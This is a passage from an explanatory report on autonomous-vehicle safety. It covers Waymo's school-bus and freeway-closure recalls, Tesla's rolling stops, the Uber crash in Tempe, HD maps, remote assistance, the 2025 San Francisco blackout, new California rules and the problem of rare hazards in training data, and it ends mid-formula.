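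On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, adds that NHTSA mentions "a large number of reported incidents" but keeps the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March."

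The fix may have reduced incidents even if most of them came after it. Cars drove with the fault for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query came almost a year later. If there were 10 incidents in the first period and 11 in the second, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 80%. Waymo's fleet also grew during that year. But a driver must stop for every school bus, and a lower rate would still fall short of what Waymo's filing promised. Waymo's reply is consistent with a real improvement, but the number of citations also depends on how many buses have cameras and how often police use the footage.

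The later incidents may not share a cause with the earlier ones. A car could pass a bus because the planner still ranks the goals wrongly in some cases, because the perception system misses the lights, or because a person gives it bad information. Only the first would mean that the recall's remedy had failed to fix the problem it targeted. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, takes the broader view that the recall did not fully address the issue. Whether it did matters more to the safety of children at the bus stop than which cause was responsible.

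### Freeway construction zones

On a freeway, a car has to avoid hazards such as debris or a vehicle that stops suddenly, and keep out of lanes closed for construction. These goals are usually compatible, but they conflict when the clearest way around a hazard is through a closed lane.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles. It states that the cars could enter construction zones and drive there at speed because they gave the wrong priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The filing lists three groups of events:

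- On 11 April 2026 one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone.
- On 19 April five cars in Phoenix did the same.
- On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes with active construction.

Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closures. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' "awareness and response" to closures, but the May events followed within a month. Waymo mentions wrong priorities only in explaining those later events, and it gives the same "and/or" explanation for all seven cars. It does not identify the hazards they were avoiding.

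The two faults can also combine. If a perception system gives a 40% probability that the cones mark a closed lane, a planner that scales the penalty for entering the lane by that probability may steer into it to avoid a smaller but more certain hazard. Better recognition would prevent that without changing the priorities.

Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, rank them higher relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down is sensible under uncertainty because it reduces the harm of a mistake, even if the system never correctly interprets the cones. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

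The incidents then started again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo vehicles entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that recurring entries into construction zones posed an "imminent hazard" to the public, and that the latest entries came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May.

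Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets to "evaluate our performance," a spokesperson said in Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. On 19 November it filed a new recall, 26E086, for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles, including those with the sixth-generation system. The remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records a similar stopgap for flooded roads, which limited where the cars could drive.

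Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries. People outside the company cannot calculate whether the June update made entries rarer, because they do not know how many closures the cars passed correctly, but entries were clearly still too frequent for California. The clusters of five, seven and three cars in a day also point to a risk that human drivers do not pose in the same way. All the cars run much the same software, so a closure that confuses one may confuse every Waymo that reaches it until someone intervenes.

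### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla chose in advance which of two conflicting goals would take priority. Some versions of its supervised system, then called Full Self-Driving Beta, let a car roll through a four-way stop without stopping, which saves time and resembles what many people do but breaks the law.

Tesla's recall filing of January 2022, which covered 53,822 cars, listed the conditions for a rolling stop. The owner had to have the function switched on, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph. Every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The system also had to have adequate visibility and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car was supposed to stop completely.

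Musk said there had been no safety issue, and Tesla knew of no crashes. The short stopping distance at 5.6 mph gives his claim some support: with a half-second delay and firm braking, a car stops in about 2 metres. But three of the conditions depended on what the car detected, so the function offered least protection to a pedestrian the cameras had missed. A complete stop gives the system more time to detect that pedestrian and the pedestrian more time to react to the car.

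After two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to disable the function with a software update. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars, partly because the Beta system could still enter an intersection with a stop sign without stopping completely. A network trained on ordinary drivers could learn to roll through stop signs even without a setting for it, though the 2023 recall does not establish that this happened.

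### The Tempe crash

The conflict in Tempe, Arizona, was between braking for hazards and not braking for false alarms. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat at the wheel but was watching a television programme on a phone. The NTSB's final report of 2019 reconstructs what the system did:

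| Seconds before impact | Speed | Object type assigned by the system | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Radar detected her, with no predicted path into the SUV's lane |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Predicted that the object would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and other, alternating | Predicted that it would stay still or continue along the next lane |
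| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Predicted first that it would stay still, then that it would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Planned to steer around an object partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Predicted that it would be in the SUV's path; steering around it was no longer possible; a one-second delay on braking began |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Bicycle | The delay ended; the system sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
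| 0.02 | 39 mph | Bicycle | The operator took the wheel |

The SUV's small loss of speed before the alert was for a right turn on its route.

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 110 metres away, and the SUV could have stopped in about 35. The system did not predict her path because each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and so had no record of her steady movement across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

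Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression." Its engineers worried that the unfinished system would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or find another path, and the operator could take over, although the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system would use the maximum permitted braking only if that could still avoid a collision. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

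By a rough calculation, the SUV would have hit Herzberg at about 27 mph instead of 39 without the delay. This assumes that the system had commanded braking 1.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 22 metres away, and that the SUV had slowed at 7 metres per second squared, the system's limit, after 0.3 seconds for the brakes to act. The adult injury curve for an average vehicle gives a 40% chance of serious or fatal injury at the lower speed and 80% at the higher one. Removing the delay might therefore have saved her life, but the SUV would probably still have hit her unless the system had predicted her path earlier.

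Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, so that the two wouldn't interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that braking active. The simulated SUV avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

Uber stopped its road tests after the crash. Before resuming them, it removed the delay, allowed the system to brake harder and made it keep an object's history when it reclassified the object. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. In a simulation of the crash, the revised system began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The NTSB found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed. Uber sold its self-driving unit to the truck developer Aurora at the end of 2020.

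### How changes in one part affect another

A self-driving system can apply its priorities only to the situation that its perception and prediction describe. In Tempe, the one-second delay would have mattered much less if the system had predicted Herzberg's path four seconds before impact, because it could have started braking at three seconds and still stopped. In the Waymo school-bus case, a planner that had behaved acceptably with one prediction method broke the law with another.

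This makes it risky to approve a change just because the changed part performs better on its own tests. A new prediction method could be more accurate for 99.9% of vehicles but less accurate for stopped school buses, and its average score would still rise. Engineers need to know how often the whole system makes the wrong decision, and they can measure that only by running the new part with the planner that will use it.

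Strict rules help, but a rule such as "stay stopped while the lights are flashing" applies only while the system detects that they are flashing. The system also needs to retain the reason it stopped. Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November 2026 after a collision in which one of its cars had followed an officer's directions at an intersection until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the software update for that problem on 6 November. Losing an officer's instruction when the officer is out of view resembles losing Herzberg's earlier positions when her label changed, although the public account of the Waymo collision is too brief to establish the mechanism.

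End-to-end training could reduce these interactions because it adjusts every part of the network to the others, but it does not remove them. Waymo's release, by contrast, changed one method and exposed an old goal to new inputs. Retraining can also shift many decisions at once, and engineers may then find it harder to identify which goal determined a decision.

### What the companies' filings leave out

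In both filings, Waymo explains the fault under "description of the defect" and leaves the field for its cause blank. Neither filing gives the strength of the competing priorities before or after the fix. The school-bus filing says the software "reasoned" that the car should proceed, which could describe either a hand-written rule or the output of a trained network.

The same filing gives the number of citations, but not how many times cars passed buses or how often they stopped correctly. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the filing gives no figure for that either. It also does not explain how the prediction method changed or why testing missed the effect. Its chronology omits the Austin district's letter and NHTSA's investigation, which had been open since 17 October, so someone who read only the chronology would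 conclude that Waymo had found and fixed the fault entirely on its own initiative.

The "and/or" in the construction-zone filing leaves open whether the software failed to recognise cones, ranked hazards wrongly, or both. These faults need different fixes. In the version that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols." It added the changed priorities to the remedy description in the amended version of 2 July. NHTSA's own records are no more specific. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) lists the faulty component as self-driving software.

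Companies have reasons to keep such details private. Competitors could use them, and injured people could cite them in court. Recall reports are mainly meant to identify the affected vehicles and the remedy, but they can include more detail. In 2022, Tesla's report gave the speed and conditions for a rolling stop.

The Tempe report is far more informative because the NTSB had access to the system's data and designers. It gives the length of the braking delay, the reason for it and the limit on braking afterwards. The board may publish a similar report on the school bus incidents. The NTSB says Waymo and the Austin district are parties to that investigation, which also covers an incident on 14 January 2026 involving a bus on a special-needs route. Koopman expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026.

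## How far the cars depend on maps and remote staff

Waymo addressed its cars' trouble with closed freeway lanes partly by improving the help they get from outside the car. Self-driving cars can get such help from maps that people prepare before a trip and from remote workers who respond to the cars' requests during it.

### What a detailed map contains

A phone's navigation map represents most roads as single lines, which is enough to tell a driver where to turn. A high-definition map records every lane, usually to within about 10 centimetres. It includes lane edges, kerbs, stop lines, crossings and speed limits, and links each traffic light to the lanes it controls. Many of these maps also include a three-dimensional record of walls, poles and the road surface, which the car uses to locate itself. To build one, a developer typically drives sensor-equipped cars down each street several times,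 aligns the recordings, removes parked cars and other temporary objects from them, and has software and people label what remains.

The map can fill gaps in what the sensors detect. If a parked van hides the lane markings behind it, the stored lane edges still show where the lane goes. The map also narrows the search for a traffic light. Suppose a camera spreads 4,000 pixels across 60 degrees, and the map places a signal 100 metres ahead to within half a metre. If the car knows its own position and heading well, it can look for the light in a patch about 40 pixels wide, 1% of the image's width. This makes it much less likely to mistake a shop sign or a tail light for the signal.

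Some traffic rules are easier to store in a map than to detect from the road. For example, a map can include the boundaries and hours of a school zone, so the car does not have to read a small sign as it passes. But if the lower speed limit applies only while a light flashes, the car still has to detect the light.

### Finding the car's position on the map

Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres among tall buildings, because the signals bounce off them. A traffic lane is only about 3.5 metres wide, so the car needs a better method. It starts by estimating how far it has moved since the last calculation, using its wheel sensors and instruments that measure acceleration and turning. Software then shifts and rotates the latest lidar scan until it fits the stored map as closely as possible. In a simple version, it looks for the position (*x*, *y*) and heading *θ* that minimise

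E = Σᵢ ‖ R(θ)pᵢ + (x, y) − mᵢ ‖²

Here *pᵢ* is a point the lidar measured relative to the car, *R(θ)* rotates it to match the car's heading, and *mᵢ* is the nearest point on the map. Cameras can do a similar job with lane markings and poles.

The software combines the position estimates from the car's movement and from map matching, weighting each by its precision, as it does with readings from different sensors. If the movement estimate has a typical error of 20 centimetres and the map match has one of 10 centimetres, the combined error is about 9 centimetres. Heading matters as much as position, since a heading error of half a degree misplaces a lane edge by about 50 centimetres at a distance of 60 metres.

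Locating a car by matching its sensor readings to a map requires distinctive surroundings. A tunnel's smooth walls look the same to the sensors all the way along, so matching them to the map gives the car's position across the road but not along it. If the wheel sensors overestimate distance by 1%, the car's estimated position will be off by 5 metres at the end of a 500-metre tunnel.

Checks on the car's position can also fail. In October 2021 a test vehicle from the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts NHTSA's finding that a diagnostic program could wrongly flag a harmless rounding difference as a location error. The automated driving system shut down, and the vehicle crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai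 corrected the code on the three affected vehicles. Even if the location error had been real, the shutdown would have been a poor response, because a car that has lost its place on the map can usually still detect the road edge and brake under control.

### When the road has changed

A map starts to go out of date as soon as the survey ends. If a city adds a stop sign, a car that relies on the old map may run it. If the city removes one, the car will merely stop where it doesn't need to. Developers therefore have the car compare the map with its sensor readings, but most of the differences it finds may not reflect real changes to the road.

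Suppose one stretch of lane in 1,000 has changed since the map was last updated. The car's software flags 95% of the changed stretches, but also 1% of the unchanged ones, perhaps because a puddle hides the paint. When it flags a stretch, the chance that the road has changed is only about 9%. If a second car flags the same stretch and its errors are independent of the first car's, the chance rises to about 90%. A large fleet can therefore confirm changes quickly, unless the cars' errors have the same cause, such as a puddle that both cars pass.

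The first car to arrive has no such confirmation. It can slow down and rely more on its sensors, but this works only if they detect the change. The Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes in Phoenix failed to recognise the closures. Advance notice of planned roadworks can prevent some of these errors, but not those involving cones that a crew put out ten minutes ago. Operators can also use the map to keep cars away from a hazard, as Waymo did with flooded roads.

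### Driving without a detailed map

Tesla's and Wayve's cars don't use high-definition maps, so their networks have to work out from current sensor data where the lanes are and which traffic light applies to each lane. The cars still need a route, which an ordinary navigation map can supply. Doing without high-definition maps avoids the cost of surveying and labelling streets, and it means an outdated survey can't lead a car to follow a lane that no longer exists.

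A car without a stored map has to infer more about each junction. If snow covers the markings or a truck blocks the view of a turning lane, it has to guess the layout from the traffic and from similar junctions in its training data. An unlit traffic light at night is harder still, because the car may treat the junction as having no signal. A map that included the light's position would let the car detect that a signal should be there.

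Supporters of map-free driving also argue that companies cannot keep extending detailed maps as a service grows. The United States has roughly 4 million miles of public road, which 100 survey cars, each covering 200 miles a day, could drive once in 200 days. Labelling and updating the maps would probably cost more than the driving. But Waymo's fleet covers about 4 million miles a week, mostly on the same city streets, so it can keep checking the map where its passengers travel. The cost of mapping is a stronger objection for a carmaker whose customers may drive anywhere than for a taxi company with a fixed service area.

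To measure what the map contributes, a developer would have to test one system on the same roads with its map, without it, and with deliberate errors in it. As with sensors, comparing the companies' safety records would not isolate the map's effect.

### A request for help, step by step

Neither a map nor a trained network covers every situation, so driverless cars can also send questions to people elsewhere. In early 2026, seven American developers described how this works in letters to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its remote workers to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The other six were Waymo, Tesla, the Amazon-owned robotaxi company Zoox, and the developers May Mobility, Motional and Nuro. The details differ, but a typical request goes through these steps:

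1. **Trigger.** The software meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. A Motional car stops safely first. A Waymo may send a request even when it could proceed with confidence.
2. **Question.** The car sends live images and either a question or a proposed plan. Waymo's system passes the request to a free worker with a certificate for that type of question, which may be as simple as whether the cabin is clean.
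3. **Answer.** The worker answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path. At Motional, this might be two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. Waymo puts the average wait at "a matter of seconds," and its worker then returns to a pool to await the next request.
4. **Check.** The car compares the suggestion with its current sensor readings. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.
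5. **Action.** The car carries out the suggestion, changes it or rejects it, and keeps control of the steering and brakes throughout.

An Aurora truck that gets no answer from remote staff is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars stop or stay stopped when they lose the connection, and the company may send someone to the scene. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a place to pull over.

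These plans mostly concern a lost connection. The safest response is less obvious when the connection works but the answer is slow. A car that waits in its lane avoids acting on a wrong guess, but it may block an ambulance. Waymo also states in its letter that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before a worker answers. The car did not need help with those, so the remaining questions matter more for judging how far it depends on people.

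### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, unlike remote assistance, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates the car. Of the seven companies, only Tesla allows remote driving. Its staff may take control as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla argues that this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services. Its staff can also move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, change its destination or restart its systems.

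Waymo's position is less clear-cut than the title of its *Advice, not control* (2026) suggests. To get a stopped car off a fast road and onto the shoulder, a remote worker can use a tool that prompts the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, although the worker decides when the car moves and roughly where it goes. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

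Delay is much more dangerous in remote driving. Suppose video takes 150 milliseconds to reach the worker, the worker takes one second to react, and the command takes another 150 milliseconds to reach the car. In those 1.3 seconds, a car travels 5.8 metres at 10 mph and more than 17 metres at 30 mph, so Tesla's speed limit is a sensible precaution.

When remote staff advise a car, the time they need to understand the scene matters more than the time the signal takes. Waymo's connection to its overseas staff is 100 milliseconds slower in each direction than its connection to its American staff, which adds only 4% to the wait if an answer takes five seconds. But a school bus can extend its stop arms within those five seconds, so the car has to check the scene again before it acts on the answer.

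### What the Senate inquiry found

Markey wrote to the companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) combines their letters with answers they gave later to his staff:

| Company | One-way delay | Location of remote staff | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Michigan | No |
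| Motional | 300 ms from the car; 80 ms to the car | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US; 250 ms abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | United States | No |

None of the seven companies would disclose how often staff help the cars. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. May Mobility argued that comparisons would be misleading because companies count requests in different ways. A common definition would solve that problem. Motional came closest to an answer. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and the share has since fallen to about 6%. This suggests that its cars became better at getting round obstacles, but Motional did not give the number of requests, which could have risen for other reasons.

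Markey's office criticised Waymo for employing about half of its remote staff in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them in local American road rules and reserves the most complex tasks, such as handling collisions, for staff in the United States. The companies do not use remote advice to avoid collisions, so the office's warning that every millisecond counts when a car is in danger applies only to remote driving. The office acknowledged that no research or federal standard identifies a dangerous delay for advice. Its complaint about secrecy is stronger, because outsiders cannot judge how much the cars depend on help without knowing how often they receive it.

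### Why the staffing ratio does not reveal the frequency of help

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At first sight this suggests that the cars rarely need help. But the ratio depends on how long each request takes as well as how often requests arrive. If *B* workers are busy on average and each request takes a time *h*, the staff handle

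λ = B / h

requests per unit of time. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour on average. Two sets of assumptions give very different results:

| Workers busy at any moment | Time per request | Requests per hour | Miles between requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 of 70 | 20 seconds | 6,300 | 4 |
| 14 of 70 | 5 minutes | 168 | 142 |

Waymo says interactions usually last only seconds, which makes the first row more plausible for simple questions. But the result would not show how often the cars needed driving advice, because the 70 workers also check cabins and respond to collisions. And if a car resolves a question before a worker opens it, the request may take up no staff time, so the staffing figures would not reflect it.

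The ratio is also an average over the day, so a company could employ enough remote staff for an ordinary Saturday and still have far too few when hundreds of cars run into the same problem at once.

### The Austin school bus

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two lanes in each direction with no barrier between them, so Texas law required traffic on both sides to stop. It was daylight, and the road was dry.

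An empty Waymo approached the bus from the opposite direction in the left eastbound lane and, according to the NTSB, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its question about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and another car drove past in the right eastbound lane. A worker in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No." The Waymo passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

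Every company in the Senate inquiry had assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox made an especially broad claim, that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk." Markey's office cited the Austin event as grounds for doubt. The event weakens the companies' general claim, though it involved a Waymo and so does not test Zoox's system.

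A car can check a suggested path against its own sensor readings and reject it if it would hit a cyclist. Waymo's letter makes this narrower claim about paths, and what happened in Austin doesn't contradict it. But the worker there supplied a fact, not a path. The car had requested that fact because its software couldn't determine it confidently, so the software had limited means of catching a wrong answer.

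The car could still have treated the worker's answer as uncertain. Suppose the perception system had put the probability of active signals at 80%, and workers answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. A "No" would lower the probability to about 4%. If passing a bus that is loading children is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the probability is above about 1%, so it should have stayed where it was. These numbers are illustrative, and Waymo has not published how its software weighs an answer. They show that even a very reliable worker's answer should not always determine what the car does, especially when it could wait for the bus to leave or ask a second person.

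Markey's office also asked whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence might have contributed to the mistake. The worker was in Michigan, so the event is not evidence against overseas staff. The NTSB has not explained the mistake.

In 2025 Waymo invited TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, to audit its remote-assistance programme. The auditors examined staff training and whether the work counted as assistance or driving, and confirmed that the programme followed the industry's recommended practice. Waymo has published no figure from the audit for how often workers give wrong answers.

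### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some also requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. Its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a "concentrated spike" and created a backlog.

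Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to give the number of stopped cars at a hearing on 9 January, citing trade secrets. It published the figures three weeks later. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

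Some later accounts confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. Both the county transportation authority (SFCTA) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, about two for each car in the area.

Waymo's total workforce should have been large enough for the day as a whole. Even if all 7,000 crossings had each needed 30 seconds of a worker's time, they would have taken 58 hours, and seventy workers provide 770 hours between noon and 11 p.m. But if half of the crossings had come within one hour, they would have kept 29 people busy for that whole hour, on top of the usual requests from every other city. If only some of the staff were certified to answer that question, the shortage would have started sooner.

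Once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the wait keeps growing. If *λ* is the rate of requests, *μ* the rate at which staff can answer and *t* the time since the overload began, a new request waits for about

W = (λ/μ − 1)t

If requests arrive 20% faster than staff can handle them, the wait reaches 12 minutes after one hour, assuming no car withdraws its request. This seldom happens on a normal day, because cars in different streets need help at different times. In a power cut, hundreds of cars request help with the same problem at once. The stopped cars then cause congestion, which can lead other cars to request help. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. The cars may have to move in a particular order to clear such a jam, which is difficult if staff handle each request separately.

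The city describes more serious disruption than Waymo does. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because ending the rides did not immediately clear the cars from the streets. In seven of the incidents, stopped Waymos blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

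Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it probably on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city also describes three emergencies in which Waymos got in the way:

- At 2:20 p.m. firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo blocked its route.
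- A Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire reported at 5:32 p.m. The city had twice sent companies a message to avoid the area. Sixteen minutes after the second message, a dispatcher was still on hold.

Waymo's explanation does not fit the firefighters' encounter, which happened more than two hours before the surge in requests. Waymo also states in its filing that the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the early hours of the outage. The encounter may have had a different cause, such as the emergency scene itself. The city cautions that its records were not made for judging driverless cars and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the outage.

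There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025, when San Francisco dispatchers handling an emergency made five calls to the same hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo addressed the problem only after a text message from the mayor. This supports Koopman's judgement, reported by Fortune (2025), that the December stoppages were an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. But the two are hard to separate completely, because Waymo's engineers had programmed the cars to wait for an answer, so they blocked streets when there were too few staff to respond.

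Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests before crossing dark junctions. These changes should prevent a repeat, but they also remove some human checks. They would help less in an earthquake, which might cause many different problems at once and damage the phone network too. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised but would not give the ratio of remote workers to cars or the number of extra staff they had hired.

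### New rules and proposed laws

California updated its rules for self-driving cars on 28 April 2026. Remote assistants must be trained, hold a valid driving licence and be able to bring a car to a controlled stop. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can continue to employ staff in the Philippines. An earlier draft would have required permits for both remote assistants and remote drivers, but the final version requires them only for remote drivers, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies must also respond promptly when officials order cars out of an area.

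Since 1 July 2026, self-driving car companies in California have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Before the rule, one dispatcher waited on the line for most of an hour. But the rule applies to calls from people, and the California Assembly Transportation Committee mentions no limit on how long a car may wait for remote staff to answer and no minimum number of staff per car.

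The rules also require companies to report "vehicle immobilizations," which include only stops in a traffic lane that end with someone retrieving or driving the car. More than 96% of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco would therefore not count, however long they lasted. The Public Utilities Commission's separate definition covers them, but companies usually claim that those reports are confidential.

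There are no equivalent federal rules on remote staff. On 31 March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and said the senator was writing a bill on the location and qualifications of staff, connection delays and reporting. He does not appear to have introduced it by early December. In July Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from the Bay Area, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would set national standards to keep driverless cars from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Another bill, described in CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*, would let the Transportation Secretary set requirements for the remote assistants and remote drivers of driverless trucks.

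## Situations missing from the training data

Driverless cars need remote staff partly because no set of recordings contains every situation they will meet. Most drivers will never come across a loose horse, a sofa in the fast lane or a burst water main, but there are so many hazards like these that a large fleet meets one or another all the time.

### Why rare events are common

As an illustration, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, and a car encounters each kind once per 100 million miles on average. If a developer records 10 million miles of driving, each kind will appear an average of 0.1 times, so the chance that the recordings contain no examples of a given kind is e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. About 905 of the 1,000 kinds would therefore be missing from the data. A car would encounter one of those missing kinds about once every 110,000 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week,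 as Waymo's does, would encounter one about 36 times a week.

Most of these encounters would end harmlessly. If the software handled 99 out of 100 hazards it was never trained on, the fleet would have one failure about every three weeks.

More generally, if hazard *i* occurs *λᵢ* times per mile, the hazards still missing after *n* miles of recording occur at a combined rate of

U(n) = Σᵢ λᵢ e^(−λᵢn)

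How quickly this rate falls depends on how the risk is spread. In 2018 Koopman warned that driving hazards may have a "heavy tail", with much of the total risk coming from an enormous number of extremely rare events. The right-hand column of this table shows the effect of spreading the same total risk over 100,000 kinds of hazard, each met once per 10 billion miles. The figures are the number of times a week that a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet a hazard not yet in the data.

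| Miles recorded | 1,000 kinds of hazard | 100,000 kinds of hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| 10 million | 36 | 40 |
| 100 million | 15 | 40 |
| 200 million | 5 | 39 |
| 1 billion | 0.002 | 36 |

A developer can eventually fix 1,000 kinds of hazard by correcting each one as its cars meet it. But if there are 100,000 kinds, fixing every one met in a billion miles would reduce encounters with unfixed hazards by only a tenth. Overall risk would barely change, even if every fix worked perfectly. Koopman therefore objects to improving a car by correcting its failures one at a time.

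Zhu and colleagues point out that frequent retraining on unusual cases may make a model lose skills it already had. They also note that even one category, such as roadworks, varies too much in layout, weather and traffic for anyone to record every version. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes, which continued after a software update meant to end it, is consistent with these problems.

The usual reply to Koopman is that a car does not need a separate fix for each hazard. A car that stops for anything solid in its path can deal with the sofa and the horse without telling them apart, and training on sofas may also help it with mattresses. In terms of the table, one general skill merges thousands of rare kinds of hazard into a single common kind. This reply works well for solid objects, but less well for hazards where braking is the wrong response or where the danger has no obvious shape,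 such as deep water or an officer's hand signal.

A developer could use its own logs to estimate which column is closer to the truth. By a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised, the share of future meetings that will involve a new kind of hazard is roughly

f₁ / N

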